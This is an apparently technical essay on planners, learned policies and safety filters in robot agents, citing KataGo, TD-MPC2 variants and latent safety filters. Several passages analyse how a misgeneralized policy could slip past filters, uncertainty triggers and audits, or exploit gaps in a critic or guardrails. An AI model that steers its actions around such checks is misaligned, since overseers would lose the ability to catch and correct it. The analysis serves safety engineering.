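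The selection rule supports this reading. With $c = 1.5$ and 10 million simulations, an untried move with a prior of 0.001 has a bonus of about 4.7. Two values of $Q$ can differ by at most 2, so the search would certainly try the move. KataGo's rule differs in its details, but with this much search, a low prior can hardly explain why KataGo misses a saving move in the current position. Positions deeper in the tree get far fewer simulations, so the policy may still keep the search from trying the attacker's best replies there.

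KataGo's policy and critic are two outputs of one network, as in AlphaZero, so they may also share the fault. Wang, Gleave and colleagues compared a ring position with one in which a single stone broke the ring. The network's activations were similar up to layer 25 but differed strongly in a few channels of layer 26. Training on ring positions changed the same channels. If the network represents rings badly at that layer, both outputs can go wrong.

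Engineers could test whether the policy or the critic causes a mistake by swapping one part at a time. They could keep the critic and replace the policy's priors with equal probabilities for all moves, though this would make the search much slower. If the planner then avoids the mistake, the policy's priors were steering the search away from the better move. If it still makes the mistake, they could restore the policy and replace the critic's forecasts with the results of simulated games played to the end.

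A planner can still produce poor plans without a policy. Destrade and colleagues attribute their planner's imperfect results to errors in the learned distances it minimizes, particularly between states that are far apart, because the training data contain few such pairs.

Tseng and colleagues have ruled out KataGo's type of network as the underlying cause and suggest that it may be self-play. A program that only meets an opponent with its own strength and reasoning may settle into a style in which certain positions never occur. Its critic then learns to judge groups of stones in a way that works in those games but fails on rings. If they are right, the planner fails partly because the policy and the search never produced the games it needed to learn from. This remains a hypothesis, and adding hand-picked ring positions to the training data has so far not removed the weakness.

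### When planner and policy drift apart

TD-MPC2 has the reverse arrangement. The planner collects the training data, while the policy is trained to choose actions that the critic rates highly. The policy is still involved in what the critic learns. After a step with reward $r$ that leads to state $z'$, the critic's training target is

$$r + \gamma\,Q\big(z', p(z')\big),$$

where $p(z')$ is the action the policy would take next and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The critic thus learns how well things would go if the policy took over. The planner looks only a few steps ahead and uses this estimate for everything that comes afterwards.

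Suppose one plan ends in front of a hurdle and another on open ground. The planner could clear the hurdle and go on to earn 10 points, but the policy would fall and earn 2. Either would earn 5 from the open ground. A critic that accurately predicts the policy's score gives the hurdle a value of 2, so the planner chooses the open ground, although it could have cleared the hurdle. The policy's weakness determines the planner's choice here even though the critic is accurate.

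Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, found the conditions for this in TD-MPC2. On Walker Run, a simpler simulated running task, the policy alone performed about as well as the planner. When a simulated humanoid or dog had to run, the planner did well but the policy hardly improved. The planner corrected the policy more and more as training went on, but it also scored its plans with a critic that estimated the value of following the weaker policy. Their remedy, BMPC, trains the policy to imitate the planner, as in expert iteration. Replanning every training example would be too slow, so BMPC refreshes only a small share of the stored plans at a time.

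The critic can also be wrong. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the returns its policy earned. The estimates were 15% too high for a simple hopping robot with 4 action dimensions, 231% too high for a trotting dog with 36, and 2,159% too high for a running humanoid with 61. The researchers attribute the errors to a mismatch between planner and policy. The critic is trained to estimate the value of actions the policy would take, but the data contain the planner's actions. If the critic overrates an action that only the policy would take, the planner may never try it, so the error persists.

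In a toy example, an agent can end up in one of two final states, and the critic overrates the worse one. From one starting point, a planner that looks one step ahead finds enough real reward to choose correctly every time, so it never visits the overrated state. From another starting point, the same error makes it choose the worse state. An agent that followed the critic would have gone to the overrated state at once and learned that the reward there was lower than predicted.

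Lin and colleagues added a term that keeps the policy close to the planner's recorded behavior. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code and leaves the planner's procedure unchanged. The results below come from a later comparison on four simulated humanoid tasks in *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026). Higher scores are better, and the benchmark's reference scores for these tasks are between 700 and 800.

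| Task | TD-MPC2 | BMPC | TD-M(PC)² | PL-MPC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Running | 196 | 358 | 852 | 658 |
| Sitting, hard version | 744 | 576 | 821 | 635 |
| Hurdles | 86 | 165 | 199 | 466 |
| Balancing, hard version | 102 | 104 | 98 | 387 |

The most direct evidence that the policy steers the planner comes from Lin and colleagues. They changed how the policy learns, and performance in running rose from 196 to 852. These systems plan before every action, so the planned behavior itself improved. The same change did nothing for balancing, so the effect depends on the task.

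Boyalakuntla and colleagues treat planning and learning as a closed loop, in which an error at one point affects the data collected at the next. Their new method, PL-MPC, makes three changes to TD-M(PC)². The critic learns from more of the robot's actual rewards before relying on its own forecast. The planner gives the critic less weight where the estimates from several trained copies of it differ. The policy imitates the planner's actions more strongly when they come from episodes that went well. PL-MPC helped most on hurdles and balancing, where the earlier fix had failed, but it did worse than TD-M(PC)² at running and sitting. Its scores also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 255 on the balancing task.

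Closer agreement is not always better. Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, train the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(z,a)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{planner}}\big),$$

which is again value minus a penalty for departing from a prior, except that here the policy is tied to the planner. With $\lambda = 0$ the method reduces to TD-MPC2's way of training the policy, and with a very large $\lambda$ it reduces to pure imitation, as in BMPC. Intermediate settings learned faster and performed better than either extreme. Serra-Gomez and colleagues warn that a policy which only clones the planner may settle too early on a mediocre solution. It would then propose that solution back to the planner, although the planner's random candidates offer a way out.

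Some evidence suggests that those candidates matter. According to *Dream-MPC* (2026), when TD-MPC2 was trained without its planner, its critic predicted nearly the same low value for every episode, apparently because the training data contained no behavior that earned more. The errors were much smaller when the sampling planner collected the data. The critic's estimates were still too low, whereas Lin and colleagues found them far too high, so the direction of the error seems to vary with the task or the setup. Both results link the error to actions missing from the training data.

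None of these experiments tested whether a policy had learned a value of its own. The policies were weak or out of date, which made the planners perform worse. A policy with a mistaken goal could influence a planner in the same ways, and the mistaken goal might be harder to notice because the policy's proposals would be competent.

### Are hybrids the dangerous case?

Millidge, who distinguished direct from amortized optimizers, said in an online discussion that he expects future AI systems to combine the two. His example is AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, in which learned heuristics start and guide a search, and the results of the search improve the heuristics. He thinks that most of the danger comes from such combinations, more than from scaling up systems that only generate text or images.

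Another participant doubted this, replying that direct optimization had not worked at scale and that AlphaZero was still extremely good without its tree search. On this view, most of the performance comes from the learned heuristics. The tournament by Ruoss and colleagues suggests that he understated how much search contributes. AlphaZero's policy was rated 693 points below the full program, so it would score only about 2% in games between them.

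Millidge's concern fits LeCun's design well. Unguided search is too slow to find much in a large space of plans, while a policy used without search stays close to what its training covered. When the policy guides the search, the two can find effective plans that nobody has seen before, including plans that exploit an error in the critic or a gap in the guardrails. The policy makes some of those plans easy to find and keeps the planner from considering some better ones.

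## Can the fixed objective check the fast policy as it acts?

A robot with a tenth of a second to act can't wait for a full search, but it may have time to predict the results of a few possible actions and evaluate them with the objective. If this check works, it matters less whether the policy has learned habits or values, because the check would catch bad actions that come from either. Engineers can design the system to choose among the policy's proposals using the objective, override the policy when it is about to break a rule, or hand control to the planner when the policy seems unreliable.

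### Scoring the policy's proposals

The simplest check uses only modules already in LeCun's design. As in WARP-JEPA, the policy proposes several action sequences, the world model predicts their results, and the objective picks one. Checking takes up most of the time for each decision. In one version of WARP-JEPA, the top-level network produces 32 candidates in 0.6 milliseconds, while predicting and scoring their results takes about 30 milliseconds. The processor handles the candidates in parallel, so adding more takes little extra time. In a test by Li and colleagues, an episode took 2.31 seconds with 32 candidates and 2.25 seconds with one, compared with 44.3 seconds for online planning.

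Success on 150 block-pushing tasks rose from 18.7% with one candidate to 38.7% with four and 48.0% with 32. When Li and colleagues replaced the network's candidates with 32 random ones, the system failed at every task. Choosing by predicted cost clearly helps, but it needs good candidates. The gain from 18.7% probably overstates the benefit, because training had spread the network's candidates over different routes, and a network trained to give a single answer would likely do better on its own.

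The objective still can't select an action that the policy didn't propose, and more proposals may not solve this. All the proposals come from the same weights, so if the network doesn't treat a vase on a light tile as an obstacle, all 32 may go through the vase.

The world model's errors also affect the check. In a four-level version of WARP-JEPA, the top level predicted 40 steps at a time, too coarsely to capture the contact between the agent and the block. Every planning method Li and colleagues tried with it succeeded in at most 1.2% of tasks.

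Ranking alone also doesn't show when every proposal is bad. The best proposal might score 60 because it would break a vase, or only because the room is long. The engineers can tell these cases apart by checking the vase term separately, which is 50 in the first case and 0 in the second. They could set a limit on that term and stop the robot if every proposal exceeds it.

### Filters that override the policy

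A safety filter enforces such limits by replacing the policy's action when it would lead to a violation. It has to act while the violation can still be avoided. For example, a robot that moves toward a staircase at 1 meter per second and can slow down by 0.5 meters per second each second needs $1^2/(2 \times 0.5) = 1$ meter to stop, so the filter must start braking at least 1 meter before the edge.

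Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, developed a general method, the predictive safety filter. The policy proposes an action $u_L$, and the filter looks for a backup plan $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ that solves

$$\min \lVert u_L - u_0 \rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i),\;\; x_i \in X,\;\; u_i \in U,\;\; x_N \in S.$$

Here $f$ is the model, and $X$ and $U$ are the permitted states and actions. $S$ is a set of states for which engineers already have a controller that keeps the system safe. For the household robot, $S$ could be the states in which it stands still on level ground. If a backup plan can begin with the policy's action, the robot carries out that action. Otherwise it takes the nearest action that can begin one. If the filter finds no new plan at some step, the robot follows the rest of the previous plan into $S$.

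So once the robot has one safe plan, it always has an alternative to the policy's proposal. The argument doesn't depend on why the policy proposed the action, so it covers a policy with crude habits, a policy that competently pursues the wrong goal, and a human driver.

It does depend on the model. Wabersich and Zeilinger assume that the model's errors stay within a known bound with some probability, that the controller can correct small deviations, and that a backup plan exists at the start. If the bound is small enough, the system respects its constraints at all times with at least that probability. To leave room for errors, the filter tightens the limits on later steps of the plan by the fraction

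$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho^{\,i}}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}},$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the size of the margin and $\rho$ reflects how quickly the controller can correct a deviation. In their example, $\epsilon$ is 0.02 and $\rho$ is 0.99, so the limits at step 20 are about 38% tighter than the real ones. The task was to swing a simulated pendulum up to 180 degrees without passing 185. The learning policy managed it after eight attempts without breaking a limit, whereas it did break limits without the filter.

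This filter has to solve a planning problem before every action, though an easier one than the full planner's, since any acceptable plan will do. Small deviations from the model's assumptions can also leave this problem without a solution. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second problem with softened constraints. It always has a solution, which guides the system back to states where the original filter works.

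### Checking the policy in advance

It is faster to do all the checking before the policy goes into use. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues did this for a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (2018). They designed a planner that keeps the reactor stable and within its limits even if the coolant setting is off by up to 0.0051 on a scale from 0 to 2. They trained a network on 1.6 million of the planner's answers and ran it from 34,980 random starting states. In 99.87% of these runs, the network stayed within this tolerance at every step until the reactor reached a region where a simple controller could take over.

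Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives the margin to subtract:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.01)}{2 \times 34{,}980}} \approx 0.0087.$$

We can therefore be 99% confident that the network keeps the reactor safe and stable from at least 99% of starting states. It takes 3 milliseconds per decision, compared with 710 for the planner. Building and testing the network took about 500 hours on a four-core computer.

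The guarantee covers only starting states drawn in the same way as the test states, in a reactor that obeys the same equations. The tile-avoiding policy described earlier would pass any number of such tests in the old rooms, but nothing would stop it from hitting a vase on a light tile.

### Filters on learned world models

Household robots rarely come with exact equations or a list of safe states. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter from a learned world model and camera images that people had labeled as showing a failure or not. A classifier gives each latent state $z$, the world model's internal description of a scene, a margin $\ell(z)$ that is negative if a failure has occurred. The filter's value function is

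$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted next state after action $a$. $V$ is the smallest margin the robot will encounter if it acts as cautiously as possible from now on. If a robot has just yanked an open bag of candy upward, $\ell$ may still be positive while $V$ is already negative, because the candy will spill whatever the robot does next.

A value network and a safety policy learn from the world model's predictions. The filter predicts one step ahead with the proposed action, and the safety policy takes over if the value network's output, $V$, falls below a threshold. The filter ran 15 times per second on a real robot arm.

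In a simulated task, the robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The filter cut violations from 36% to 20% of 50 runs. On the arm, Nakamura and colleagues tested a policy that lifted open bags by the wrong end because the bag in its training demonstrations had been secretly sealed. The policy spilled candy in about 73% of 15 runs without the filter and about 26% with it, and three of the four remaining spills were a single piece. The filter also worked with bags of other colors, but it failed with the stiffer bags of two kinds of M&M's. The camera showed these bags clearly, but the world model had not learned how they move.

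Their world model's training data had to include 150 deliberate spills, because a filter can prevent only failures that the world model can predict. A policy with a mistaken goal might cause failures that nobody thought to include in that data.

### What the filter can see

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, found a more basic problem by simulating a ball rolling through a maze with a randomly placed block. The block is visible in the camera image, but a world model trained only to predict may leave it out of its latent state. They compared three filters: one that reads the planner's latent state, one that reads a latent state trained for both prediction and safety, and one with its own encoder trained only on safety labels.

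They calibrated all three to accept at most 2% of hazardous actions. To set the threshold, they took one hazard from each of 598 episodes and ranked them by danger score. If a new hazard comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to land in any of the 599 positions in the ranking, so a threshold at the 11th-lowest score misses it with probability at most 11/599, or 1.8%.

| What the filter reads | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Scene pairs told apart |
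|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Planner's latent state | 30.2% | 15.3% | 0% |
| Jointly trained latent state | 31.8% | 11.6% | 10% |
| Separate safety encoder | 16.1% | 2.9% | 86% |

Each of the 600 scene pairs in the last column shows the same ball and action with the block in two places, making the action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state couldn't tell the two scenes apart in any pair. It still met the 2% target, because most hazards came from the walls, but it accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. It also rejected so many actions that the planner reached only 39% of the reachable goals, compared with 72% with the separate encoder or with no filter.

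LeCun's cost module reads the same state estimate that the world model uses. If that estimate omits the block, a hard-wired penalty for touching it has no effect. The separate encoder avoids this, but it is a trained network, so the check no longer depends on hand-written code alone. Mootz and colleagues tested only one maze and one world model. They also calibrated the filters on random actions, and a policy that reliably steers toward some outcome might produce cases the filters miss far more often than random actions do.

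A world model can also make a filter too optimistic. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show a world model in an unfamiliar situation predicting that the robot will jump from a dangerous state to a safe one. Their filter treats states as unsafe when several trained predictors disagree about them. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, compare each prediction with what the robot then observes. As errors grow, their filter takes the worst value over a wider range of possible states. It can detect a stiff candy bag after the first surprising movement, but that may be too late.

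### Which objectives can become constraints

Several of LeCun's drives fit easily into a filter because engineers can measure force on a joint, temperature and battery charge, and set a limit for each. A limit on total energy use also fits if the state includes a running total. "Don't break the vase" fits if the perception module recognizes vases and the world model predicts when they break.

Other parts of an objective lose their meaning when turned into strict limits. A filter accepts every permitted action, so it doesn't distinguish a route with a total penalty of 12 from one with a total penalty of 20. Wabersich and Zeilinger say that their filter keeps a system safe but doesn't necessarily make it perform well. A strict limit also removes trade-offs. If breaking a vase carried a penalty of 50, the planner would break it to avoid something worse, while a filter would forbid breaking it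 even then. Pleasant contact with people, another of LeCun's examples, is something to increase rather than keep within a limit.

Filters therefore protect against only some learned values. If the policy ignores vases on light tiles, a good filter stops the robot before it breaks one. But if the policy sends the robot on long detours around bare dark tiles, the filter never intervenes, because the detours violate no constraint. The robot can pursue a goal that isn't in the fixed objective as long as it stays within the filter's limits.

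### When to hand control to the planner

The robot could also use the policy for routine decisions and plan the rest. Daw, Niv and Dayan, whose model of habits appeared earlier, proposed that the planning system and the habit system each estimate an action's value and the uncertainty in that estimate, and that the system with the lower uncertainty decide. The planner can work from little experience, but its long calculations add errors. The habit system needs more experience and improves with repetition.

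Suppose the planner's estimate has a variance of 0.04, and the habit system averages $n$ past rewards that each have a variance of 1. The average has a variance of $1/n$, which falls below 0.04 after 25 experiences, so the habit system then takes over. This fits Adams's finding that rats' lever pressing became a habit only after long training. The rule can fail if the food becomes repellent while the lever is away. The number of past rewards stays the same, so the habit system's calculated uncertainty is as low as before, even though its estimate is now wrong.

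SafeDAgger, a method that Jiakai Zhang and Kyunghyun Cho proposed in 2016 for self-driving cars, uses a similar rule. A second network learns to predict whether the policy's action will differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. If it predicts that it will, the expert takes over, and the expert's actions become new training data. With a planner as the expert, LeCun's agent would switch automatically from the policy to the planner. Engineers can also train several copies of the policy and call the planner when the copies disagree.

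Both triggers can fail under goal misgeneralization. The tile-avoiding policy matched the planner in every training room, so SafeDAgger's second network would have no mistakes to learn from. Five copies of the policy may all have learned to avoid dark tiles, and they would then all choose the same path through a vase on a light tile. The policy can be confident and wrong, like the CoinRun agents that asked for help too late.

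Random audits don't depend on the policy's confidence. Suppose the planner checks 5% of rooms, chosen at random, and 20% of rooms have a vase on a light tile. The probability that an audit finds the fault in any given room is then $0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.01$. Finding it takes 100 rooms on average, and the robot breaks about 19 vases in the meantime. A trigger based on predicted cost could catch the fault in the first room with a vase on a light tile. The world model predicts that the policy's action will break the vase, the objective assigns a high cost to that outcome, and the robot calls the planner. This requires a world model that represents vases even though the policy ignores them.

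WARP-JEPA switches to online planning on a fixed schedule, near the end of an episode, and not in response to uncertainty or predicted cost. A switch that reacts to danger has to allow for the planner's delay. If the policy takes 0.01 seconds and the planner 16, handing over 5% of decisions raises the average to

$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 16 \approx 0.81 \text{ seconds}.$$

The average also doesn't show the worst case, in which the robot is moving toward the stairs and has to wait 16 seconds for a plan. The robot needs a filter that can stop it before it reaches the stairs.

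### When designers change the objective

Suppose the owner buys a pale carpet and the engineers add a penalty for driving over it. The designs respond differently to this change, even if the world model already represents carpets well.

| Design | Effect of the new penalty | What engineers may have to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Immediate | The critic |
| Scored proposals | Immediate, but only among the proposals | The proposal network |
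| Predictive safety filter | Immediate once they add the constraint | The set of known safe states |
| Latent safety filter | None | The failure classifier and value function |
| Policy alone | None | The policy |

The planner applies the new penalty to every state it predicts. But LeCun's planner also relies on the critic to estimate costs beyond the end of the plan, and the critic learned from the old objective. Until engineers retrain the critic, the robot may choose a short plan that leaves it no way forward except over the carpet. Latent filters also need their value function recomputed for every added constraint, which Nakamura and colleagues list as a limitation.

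Retraining can take fairly little compute if the world model stays the same. Each of WARP-JEPA's standard proposal networks trains in 0.2 to 3.6 hours on one data-center processor. Bansal and colleagues also note that they can change LePlanner's training objective without changing its world model. These systems train on predicted cost, so engineers can put the new objective directly into the loss. A policy trained to copy a planner's actions needs new example actions, which the planner must generate under the new objective.

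Old behavior can persist if engineers only add these answers to the existing data, as DAgger does. Suppose 90,000 stored examples show the robot driving straight across a room like this one, and 10,000 new ones show it going around the carpet. A policy that fits these proportions gives the new route a 10% probability, so it still drives over the carpet if it always takes the most likely action. Replanning all the old examples at 16 seconds each would take 400 hours on one machine.

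If the objective changes only by adding a penalty, engineers can score the stored plans under the new objective and replan only those that cross the carpet. An old plan that was the best and doesn't incur the penalty is still the best, because its score is unchanged and no other plan's score has improved. If the plans that cross the carpet make up 5% of the old examples, the work takes 20 hours.

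The shortcut doesn't work when engineers remove a penalty, as in the earlier case of the vases. A stored detour around a vase incurs no vase penalty, so removing the penalty doesn't change its score, and you can't tell from the score that the detour is out of date. The planner has to solve those rooms again to find that the direct route is now better.
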